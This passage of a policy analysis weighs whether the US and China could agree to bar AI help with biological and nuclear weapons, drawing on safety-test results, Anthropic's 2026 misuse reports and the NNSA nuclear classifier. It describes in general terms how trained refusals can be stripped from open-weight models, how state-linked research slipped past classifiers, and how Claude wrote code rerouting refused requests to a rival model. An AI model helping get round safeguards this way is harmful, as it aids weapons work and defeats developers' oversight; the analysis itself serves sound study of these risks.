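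Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, runs its own platform, which monitors models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces the platform as a way to track changes over time, which one-off tests cannot do. By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to a May headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. GLM-5.2's result fits the improvement on misuse, since it refused more than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Concordia AI works with Chinese developers and would like to see them improve, so it isn't disinterested either.

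The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their overall safety practices. In July 2026 its reviewers failed xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe, and the institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The grades don't measure weapons safeguards separately, so they can't contradict CAISI's result, but they suggest that American companies don't always have good safety practices. CAISI might have found a smaller gap if its American sample, which came only from OpenAI and Anthropic, had included xAI.

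American models have also failed tests by outside experts. The New York Times obtained transcripts in which leading chatbots gave biosecurity experts information relevant to making and using biological weapons, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The companies replied that their tools do not provide enough information to cause real harm. *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests* reports that Google also said the transcripts came from older versions of Gemini and that newer ones filter out more serious requests. Because the experts were looking for failures, the transcripts do not show how often they happen.

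### Why refusals don't bind a downloaded model

A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers can have several layers of protection. The model is trained to decline certain requests, separate classifiers can check what users ask and what the model answers, and staff can ban suspicious accounts. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the trained refusals, because the classifiers and the staff stay with the company.

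People can also remove the first layer, the model's trained refusals. These are stored in its weights, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can change them to weaken the refusals while keeping most of the model's knowledge. The developer will not see this happen and cannot recall the copies, so if it later discovers a dangerous gap, it can fix only future versions. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

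A red line that depends on refusals therefore works only while the developer controls the model. For an open-weight model, it is more important to measure how much help it could give after somebody removed the refusals. OpenAI ran such a test before it released open-weight models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and judged that even this version fell short of the "High" threshold. If a model proves too capable in such a test, its developer can remove dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model, as the scientists in London recommended, or keep the weights private.

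Open-weight models are the hardest to restrain, but they are also the easiest to inspect, which is an advantage for an agreement between rivals. An American official with an account on a Chinese chatbot can see only whether it refuses a request. If the model can be downloaded, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, American experts can study its capabilities without asking Beijing for permission. The Chinese government cannot do the same with Claude or GPT-5.5.

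Safeguards can also be lost when one company copies another's model. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba and Z.ai, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers since February 2026. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology, and Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the practice stopped, so it has a reason to stress the danger. If Anthropic is right, copying can produce a model that refuses very few dangerous requests, even if the American developer's own model refuses all of them.

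### The misuse reports of September 2026

In September 2026, two companies published evidence that people had tried to use AI in ways that could support biological weapons. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, includes one case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Two days later, Anthropic published five cases from eight months of monitoring that ended in August.

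The users in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists, and none was a known terrorist. In at least four cases, the research had links to a state or military institution. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Its report separately describes Chinese and Russian users who worked on conventional weapons, but that doesn't mean the biological cases came from the same countries.

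| Case | What worried Anthropic | What its safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Funding application for virus research | Civilian applicants, but work planned at a military institute | Blocked the requests |
| Weeks of planning for virus experiments | Work that could make a virus more dangerous; a hidden identity | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Another application for virus research | A state-linked laboratory; access through a covert reseller | Did not block the work |
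| Toxin research with medical aims | State support; results that could also be harmful | Mostly did not block the work |
| Redesign of toxins | A national programme; deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not block the work |

No one in these cases told Claude that they wanted a weapon. Anthropic judged the danger by considering whether the research could make a pathogen more harmful, who would carry it out, how advanced it was and whether the user hid their identity or location. Hiding a location is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because Anthropic doesn't offer its service in these users' regions. Any scientist there has to hide their location to use Claude, even to work on a vaccine.

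Anthropic says it does not claim the scientists intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Weber may know more than Anthropic published, but the published evidence supports only the company's more cautious reading.

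Some of the work got through because Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The two toxin projects involved new substances that might become medicines, so they mostly fell outside its scope. In the third case, which Nathan Paxton cites, the work got past the classifier because it focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The user in the second case relied on older or smaller models with lighter protection. Anthropic estimates that these gave limited help, mostly with clerical work, study design and data analysis.

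Blocking did not end the first case either. The application had come through a platform that served dozens of researchers, and the platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude refused. Claude wrote much of the later code for this rerouting, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the research continued. Claude's refusals had mainly shifted the work to another company's model, which is the "safety arbitrage" that Kyle Chan warned about.

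Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had dangerous uses. Anthropic does not think the cases show an imminent threat from weapons built with Claude's help. It concludes that no classifier can allow all the good uses of advanced biology and block all the bad ones, because classifiers cannot reliably detect an expert user's intent. It therefore wants to offer its models' strongest biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

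The report serves Anthropic's interests in some ways, because describing disrupted threats makes a company look vigilant. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier over how AI companies were behaving. But the report also describes work that Anthropic's safeguards missed and a banned operator who came back, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

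### Country or company?

Overall safety practice seems to depend more on the company than on the country. The United States has both Anthropic, which publishes its own failures, and xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's review. Mistral, which works under the strictest rules, also failed. This suggests that the rules had not been enough to make a developer careful, although the European Commission could not yet enforce them when the institute published its grades.

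On weapons safeguards in particular, the country matters more, at least among the five developers in CAISI's biology test, which were OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot from China. All three Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the two American ones keep their best models on their own servers behind filters. The difference between the countries is therefore largely a difference in how the companies release their models.

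Chinese developers could close part of the gap without sharing any American views about terrorism. If Z.ai offered its next model only through its own service, with a good classifier, the model might refuse about as often as Claude does. A terrorist could strip the refusals out of an equally capable American model just as easily if its developer published the weights. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic make sacrifices to keep weapons assistance out of their products, though they don't always succeed. Chinese models are starting to refuse more, but their developers have not yet accepted the larger sacrifice of keeping a dangerous model private.

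## Does the agreement extend from bioterrorists to nuclear proliferators?

An agreement to deny AI help to bioterrorists may not extend to nuclear proliferators. A bioterrorist threatens everybody, but a nuclear proliferator is usually a state, sometimes with an ally that holds a Security Council veto, so stopping it may go against the interests of at least one great power. The usual argument for this red line starts with someone like a cult member who asks a chatbot about pathogens, and many versions then add "proliferators" as if the same rule covered both.

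The United States and China both say they oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have repeatedly disagreed over North Korea and Iran. China also accuses the United States of weakening nonproliferation rules through its submarine deal with Australia.

### What a patron has to lose

China has a defence treaty with North Korea and accounts for nearly all its recorded trade. Beijing has good reasons to dislike North Korea's nuclear weapons, which could push South Korea or Japan into building their own. But it probably fears a collapse on its border more, and that limits how hard it will press North Korea over the weapons.

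Suppose that, in the earlier two-state example, safeguards cost each country $6 billion a year, and Beijing values each country's safeguards against one particular proliferator at only $2 billion. If both countries act, China pays $6 billion for $4 billion in benefits. It would stay out of the deal even if it were certain that Washington would keep its side, so building trust would not help.

The United States protects friends too. In 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, to make an exception for India, which has the bomb but never joined the NPT. It has also long tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal.

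### North Korea and Iran

The powers used to agree more about nuclear proliferators. Between 2006 and 2017 the Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions on North Korea by unanimous vote, and in 2010 China and Russia also voted for sanctions on Iran. The powers were much more divided in the votes below, which took place in the Council and on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

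| Vote | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, May 2022: tighten sanctions on North Korea | 13–2–0 | For | Veto | Veto |
| Council, March 2024: renew the experts who monitor those sanctions | 13–1–1 | For | Abstained | Veto |
| IAEA board, June 2025: find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations | 19–3–11 | For | Against | Against |
| Council, September 2025: delay the return of UN sanctions on Iran | 4–9–2 | Against | For | For |

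Russia has moved furthest from the goal of a denuclearised North Korea. Its 2024 veto shut down the UN panel that had documented how Pyongyang evaded sanctions, and that September its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called denuclearisation a "closed issue". China has shifted more quietly. Its November 2025 arms control white paper omitted an earlier paper's support for a nuclear-free Korean Peninsula. Trump and Xi discussed North Korea when they met in Washington in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But North Korea does not appear in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

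Iran is on that list, and the two presidents have at least agreed on some language about it, though the two governments' versions differ. The White House said they had agreed that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. In the Chinese version, Iran "should honor its commitment to not developing nuclear weapons". The American version states an outcome to prevent, and a government could cite it to justify sanctions or bombing. The Chinese version refers to a promise and leaves open whether Iran has broken it, what should happen if it does, and whether it may enrich uranium for power stations. Iran has long denied wanting a bomb, so its government could probably have signed the Chinese version.

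Trump repeated the American version beside Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Open Magazine's *Trump says US-China Believe in End to Russia-Ukraine War* (2026) quotes him as saying that both countries had an interest in ensuring that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", and "We both feel that very strongly". He was speaking for Xi as well as himself, but given the September text, he was probably right that they shared the aim.

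The two governments disagree about how much China should do to achieve it. By then the United States had been at war with Iran for about ten months. Al-Monitor's *Trump-Xi summit brings no breakthrough on Iran. Here’s why* (2026) explains that China could offer Tehran economic incentives, apply diplomatic pressure or guarantee an agreement, but is in no rush. One reason is that the war ties down American forces that could otherwise help contain China in Asia. China's influence over Tehran is also limited, and Beijing would probably want something from Washington in return for using it. Trump told Fox News that he didn't need any help.

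The United States and China also have conflicting economic interests in Iran. Before the war, China bought most of Iran's oil exports, and in 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned several Chinese refineries for buying that oil. China does not have to weigh its oil supply against stopping bioterrorists.

### AUKUS, where China is the accuser

In 2021 the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under the AUKUS pact. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. China objects that two nuclear powers have never before transferred such material to a country without nuclear weapons, and says that doing so violates the purpose of the NPT. It has raised the matter at the IAEA board since November 2021. In September 2022 it sought a resolution against the pact at the agency's annual conference,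 but withdrew the text for lack of support.

The three partners reply that the treaty bans nuclear weapons, not naval reactors. The fuel will arrive sealed inside the reactors, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The partners seem to have the better argument on the text of the treaty. But China has identified a real gap, because the standard safeguards agreement allows a country to withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while a submarine uses it. Some Western arms control experts worry that a less trustworthy government could later cite Australia's example and divert the material to a bomb.

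All this would come up as soon as someone tried to write an AI rule about proliferators. Suppose an engineer in Adelaide asks an American model about shielding a naval reactor, and an engineer in Isfahan asks a Chinese model why a centrifuge vibrates. Washington would probably call the first question lawful defence work and the second proliferation. Beijing could say that the second engineer is making fuel for a power station, as the NPT allows, and that the first is the one to worry about. Technical facts won't settle the dispute, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade is already done by the time uranium is fit for a power reactor.

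Negotiators could avoid part of this quarrel by defining the line by subject, regardless of who is asking. Both countries could require public chatbots to refuse everyone help with designing a nuclear warhead. That rule would cover a terrorist, an Iranian official and a student alike, so the two countries would not need to agree on a list of proliferators. It would not cover enrichment, the subject in dispute, and it would not stop a government from giving an ally a private model.

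### The declaration of November 2026

A few hours after Trump's remark about Iran, Vladimir Putin joined him and Xi for the first three-way meeting of the Chinese, Russian and American presidents. The first three points of their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), deal with United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and "preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

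The declaration contains nothing more on the subject. It has no date for the dialogue and no steps for anyone to take, and it doesn't mention Iran, North Korea or AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), the presidents did discuss the Middle East and the Korean Peninsula, and Putin offered to work with the other two on AI governance. The three either could not agree on a sentence about these subjects for the declaration or did not try.

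Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the line about nuclear war but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

Past talks give little reason to expect a quick start. The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). American and Chinese officials have met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings in 2026, but to discuss an American allegation that China has resumed nuclear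 testing. More hopefully, Xi's statement for the summit left out China's traditional condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before it will negotiate. Xi also called on the three to "adhere to" the NPT, in remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

The declaration is reasonable evidence that the three governments share an aim, or at least want to be seen sharing it. Johnson and Gromyko declared a similar aim in 1964 and then needed two years to settle what each side would give up. If the three governments ever agree on an agenda, AI help with nuclear weapons would fit easily under preventing proliferation.

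### How much could AI help with a nuclear weapon?

The disagreement about proliferators may matter less than it seems, because an AI model can help less with getting a nuclear weapon than with getting a biological one.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA assumes that about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, could be enough for one bomb. Producing this material takes large plants, specialised equipment and usually years. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went on the sites that made the material, and less than a twentieth on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

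Design has not been the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon for decades. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and by 1967 they had a credible design. They did this without AI, but building the bomb would also have required fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply.

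Knowledge and practical skill count for more with biological weapons than with nuclear ones, because pathogens occur in nature and reproduce. The cult Aum Shinrikyo bought a sheep station in Western Australia, partly out of interest in its uranium, but never came close to building a bomb. It also sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but the attack failed because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Better advice might have corrected the anthrax failure, but not the nuclear one.

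Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model from 2026, reflects this difference. The company sets thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, whose production it calls "knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive, prone to failure", but its summary of catastrophic risks has no nuclear threshold. Specialists scored how much the model added on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the company's models has yet received a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The testers also found that people who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward, which somewhat reduces the concern about novices.

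The missing nuclear threshold doesn't prove that the nuclear risk is small. Anthropic regards nuclear weapons information as too sensitive for a private company to assess alone, so the relevant tests may be secret. In October 2024 President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The view that AI adds little to a nuclear programme therefore rests mostly on the history of such programmes, and it may become outdated. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and gives weapons development as an example. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached that threshold.

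AI could already help a state's nuclear program more than a terrorist group's. A government that has uranium, factories and a few hundred engineers might use a model to diagnose faults, write control software or find suppliers who won't ask what the parts are for. This makes the red line harder to agree on, because the powers most want to stop terrorists, who can do very little with nuclear advice, and they disagree about which states to stop.

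### The nuclear classifier

The United States has one AI safeguard made specifically against nuclear misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. The classifier sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the NNSA and Anthropic made the classifier. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what the models would reveal. They then listed indicators that separate possible weapons work from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's classification level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic built the classifier from this list. The agency could not share its secrets and the company did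 not want to hand over users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have a nearly one in ten chance of flagging none of those 80. So the lack of false alarms in the tests doesn't show that they will be rare among real users, nearly all of whom are harmless.

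When Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it raised some false alarms, flagging people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running.

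Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, dismisses the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a bomb as "security theater", according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. Khlaaf argues that a model can draw only on its training data, so if Claude's contained no nuclear secrets, there are none to protect. The objection is strong for bomb design, especially since the Livermore experiment showed that people could already design a bomb using library sources. It is weaker for engineering problems that a model can work through without any secrets. The classifier may also be useful mainly for detecting suspicious users, such as someone who spends weeks asking how to buy controlled equipment, even if Claude's answers don't help them much.

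A political dispute then threatened the partnership. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Trump told federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that in March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the technology. Anthropic could presumably keep running its existing classifier, but updating it would be harder without the agency's advice. Relations may have improved since, as Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September, but it is unclear whether the nuclear work continued.

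### Could China and the United States compare safeguards?

It is also unclear whether China has a counterpart. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns about nuclear knowledge in models, and the state bodies that run its weapons programme could have given a developer a similar list without announcing it. A classifier would do less good in China, because most leading developers there release open-weight models, which it can't protect. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a plan to share the company's approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. But American companies founded that body, and the plan depends on developers working with the NNSA, which no Chinese company could do.

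If both countries had such classifiers, secrecy would make them hard to compare. A list of the questions that worry American weapon designers is a hint about how to build a weapon, and China would learn from it what the United States considers sensitive. The two governments could avoid this by exchanging only the scores. But even if each classifier caught 95% of the prompts on its own country's list, neither government would know whether the other's list left out something important.

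Testing each other's models in secret would work better for the Americans, who can download a Chinese model and test it inside a classified laboratory. To test Claude, Chinese experts would have to send their questions to Anthropic's servers, where the American company could read them.

A more modest comparison could start from what both governments already publish. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's public lists name the equipment and materials that its members have agreed to control. American and Chinese experts could write test questions about obtaining those items illegally and share them openly, because the lists contain no secrets. The test would not cover weapon design, but it would cover the search for material and equipment, where most nuclear programmes have needed help. Washington and Beijing could run it without first agreeing about Iran.

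## Has another red line proved easier to agree?

Human control of nuclear launch has proved easier to agree on than a ban on AI help with weapons of mass destruction. Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that principle in 2024, and according to Bessent, Xi and Trump extended it to major military decisions in 2026. American and Chinese leaders have jointly announced nothing comparable about AI help for people seeking weapons of mass destruction. This is the main evidence against the claim that rivals can agree on that red line most easily.

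The evidence is not conclusive, because leaders may find it easy to make a pledge that requires very little of them. The table therefore compares the candidates on interests, clarity and burden, as well as on leaders' endorsements.

| Red line | How close are the interests? | How clear is the line? | What would it cost? | What have leaders endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weapons assistance | Very close on terrorists with contagious pathogens, which threaten both countries; much less close on nuclear proliferators, some of which have a patron | Unclear, because nobody has agreed how much help is too much | Moderate: filters, annoyed customers and limits on open-weight models, mostly at companies' expense | Nothing jointly; only Bessent's aim of keeping models from non-state actors |
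| Human control of nuclear launch | Very close, because a machine's mistake could destroy both countries | Clear for the decision to launch, unclear for the warnings and advice behind it | Almost nothing, since neither side is known to plan automatic launch | A sentence that both governments published in 2024 |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Mixed: both fear accidental escalation, but both want faster weapons | Unclear, because "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning | Little if it covers only starting a war, a lot if it covers drones and missile defence | An understanding in 2026, known in detail only from Bessent |
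| No loss of control over AI systems | Close on the outcome, but perhaps not on how likely it is | Very unclear, because no accepted test shows that a system will stay under control | Possibly very high, since it could delay each country's best models | Shared concern at Bletchley and general calls from Xi, but no joint rule |
| No AI-enabled cyberattacks | Close on criminals and runaway AI agents, opposed on spying | Unclear, because the same skills find flaws for attackers and defenders | High for governments that rely on hacking | A channel for AI incidents that names no particular risk |

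A red line on weapons assistance suits rival powers' interests about as well as one on nuclear launch, provided that it covers help to terrorists and leaves out help to proliferating states. But it is less clear and more burdensome, and it has much less endorsement.

A rule against weapons assistance compares better with the other two rules that would require real changes. A rule against losing control of AI would have to restrain the most advanced developers, and each government might worry that its own developers would hold back while the other's carried on. A rule against AI-enabled cyberattacks would restrain intelligence agencies that have no intention of stopping. Zheng Lefeng's point that neither country has to slow its own AI development applies to weapons assistance but not to loss of control. So weapons assistance is probably the easiest to agree on among the rules that would require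 real changes. This claim is narrower than the usual one, and it is still a forecast because the two governments have not yet agreed on any of those rules.

### Pledges that forbid what nobody plans

Neither the United States nor China has shown any wish to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, wanted AI to help commanders make sense of information faster, but ruled out letting it make the decision. A president could therefore promise to keep humans in control of launch without cancelling any programme. In the earlier two-state example, this makes the cost *c* close to zero, so each state would keep the rule whatever the other did.

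Such a promise can still be useful. If Beijing believed that Washington was automating its launch decisions, it might give itself less time to decide whether to launch. A credible promise not to automate them would make that less likely. But neither government can inspect the other's command system, so the reassurance depends on trust.

Even this pledge, which required little of the countries making it, took more than two years to agree. The United States, Britain and France made theirs in 2022. In February 2023 the State Department put the same commitment into a declaration on responsible military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but removed it later that year. Breaking Defense reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the department's arms control ambassador, said the department didn't want the sentence to become "a stumbling block" for countries that might otherwise endorse the text. According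 to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*, the White House disclosed in 2024 that China had refused to make such a commitment. Xi made the commitment a few months later.

A government may hesitate to sign a rule it already follows, because signing can invite questions about secret systems or give a rival a diplomatic victory. The lack of a statement on weapons assistance is therefore somewhat less discouraging. China's refusal in mid-2024 to endorse human control of nuclear weapons did not prove that it rejected the principle, since it had agreed to it by November.

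The understanding on military decisions might also constrain the two sides very little, depending on how they read it. Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how it will work. China has tended to define an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. Under that definition, a drone that chose and attacked its own targets would not count if an operator could recall it, so China could promise to avoid autonomous weapons and still build nearly everything its army wants.

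A binding treaty would test these intentions better. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports negotiating one on lethal autonomous weapons, but only "when the conditions are mature". European governments disagree about the timing. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, 42 states, including France and Germany, agreed in September 2025 that a draft set of rules was ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them. Article 36 is a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, so it has an interest in pressing London on this.

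### Why companies make weapons assistance different

A leader can keep a promise about nuclear launch by not giving an order, but to keep a promise about help with weapons, the government would have to make private companies take steps that some don't take now.

Suppose Trump and Xi announced in Miami that AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons. American officials would have to decide how much help breaks the rule and how to enforce it, although Trump opposes federal safety legislation and current commitments are voluntary. Chinese officials would have to decide what to do about developers that publish their models' weights. Both countries would need people who could test for dangerous help without publishing a guide to making the weapons. Either country could break the promise without its president knowing if a company released a model that was more capable in biology than its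 tests had indicated.

This explains much of why agreement on human control came first. The rivals may agree about terrorists, but enforcing a red line on help with weapons of mass destruction would fall to an industry that both are trying to promote.

A rule for companies is also easier in some respects. A government may be more willing to restrict its companies than its army, and both governments already regulate companies for many other reasons. Outsiders can also test public chatbots and downloaded models, but not a nuclear command system. A pledge on weapons assistance would therefore be harder to make than the nuclear one but easier to check, at least for models that the public can use.

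There is also no sharp division between easy and demanding pledges. If Sheehan is right, each country will adopt some safeguards for its own protection, and promising to keep those would be no harder than making the promise about nuclear launch. The hard part of a pledge on weapons of mass destruction concerns open-weight models, for which China would have to change more.

### The UN vote on nuclear command

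In December 2025 the world's nuclear powers had a chance to endorse human control of nuclear weapons at the United Nations, and none of them took it. Mexico had proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the systems that gather warnings, advise leaders and carry their orders. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states:

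1. demanded human control and oversight of these systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons;
2. urged nuclear-armed states that had not yet done so to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this;
3. called for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
4. put the subject on the following year's agenda.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-armed state either voted against it or abstained.

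Most of them explained their positions when the Assembly's disarmament committee considered the draft in late October. The United States, Britain and France gave a joint statement, published as France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025). Russia spoke the day before the committee voted, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). China and Pakistan spoke after the vote, according to a United Nations transcript.

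| State | Vote | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
| Russia | Against | The resolution is premature; states have no shared definition of AI or of human control; the nuclear powers should discuss it first, as part of wider strategic stability |
| China | Abstained | The text overstates the risks of military AI, touches on sensitive command systems and neglects the concerns of nuclear powers |
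| Pakistan | Abstained | The risks go beyond command systems; states differ in how much they can disclose about theirs |

None of these governments argued that a machine should decide to use nuclear weapons. The three Western powers repeated their promise to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such a decision. Pakistan said only humans should decide. China found "commendable elements" in the draft.

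The Assembly did ask for more than Xi and Biden had promised in Lima. Its resolution covers the whole command system, including the warnings that their sentence leaves out, and calls for governments to publish how they control it. These additions probably explain China's complaint about sensitive systems. They explain the Western votes less well, because "informing" a decision already includes much of what the resolution covers.

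The forum may better explain Washington's vote. At the same session, the United States opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The Assembly later approved its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*). China and Russia voted in favour.

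But the United States accepts some UN texts on technology. That autumn it joined a consensus on the security of information and communications technology, while warning against extra costs, according to its *Explanation of vote after the vote*. American officials seem to object particularly to the UN making rules about AI.

Another likely reason is that countries without nuclear weapons were trying to write rules for countries that have them. RSIS thinks the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding text. China's votes on separate paragraphs fit this explanation. It abstained even on the paragraph that only put the subject on the next year's agenda, so it was also reluctant to discuss the subject further in that forum.

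Mexico had already softened the text to win support. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland also voted in favour but wanted more detail on how to ensure human control. Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and its opportunities.

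The vote weakens the best example of a red line that was easier to agree on. Washington and Beijing agreed on one sentence about nuclear launch in a private meeting, but a year later neither voted for a wider version in public. A UN resolution on weapons assistance would avoid some of their objections, since it would not have to mention any government's nuclear command system. It would still face American hostility to UN rules on AI, and Russia could ask for a definition of "assistance", as it did for human control.

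### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have agreed before on a rule that seemed to require a change in conduct. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline for cases that officials could not resolve.

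The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Earlier that year the US government had discovered that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The new agreement would have prohibited stealing a turbine design for a Chinese manufacturer, but not stealing those records to identify American spies.

Xi agreed at least partly under American pressure. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration signalled that it was preparing sanctions. China had to weigh the value of stolen secrets against sanctions that looked likely. Nobody has made a comparable threat over AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

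The American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. But in June 2016 another American company, FireEye, reported that successful break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests had fallen by about 90% in two years.

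The agreement probably reinforced a decline that had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure as other possible causes. Hackers may also have become better at hiding, in which case the true fall was smaller than it appeared.

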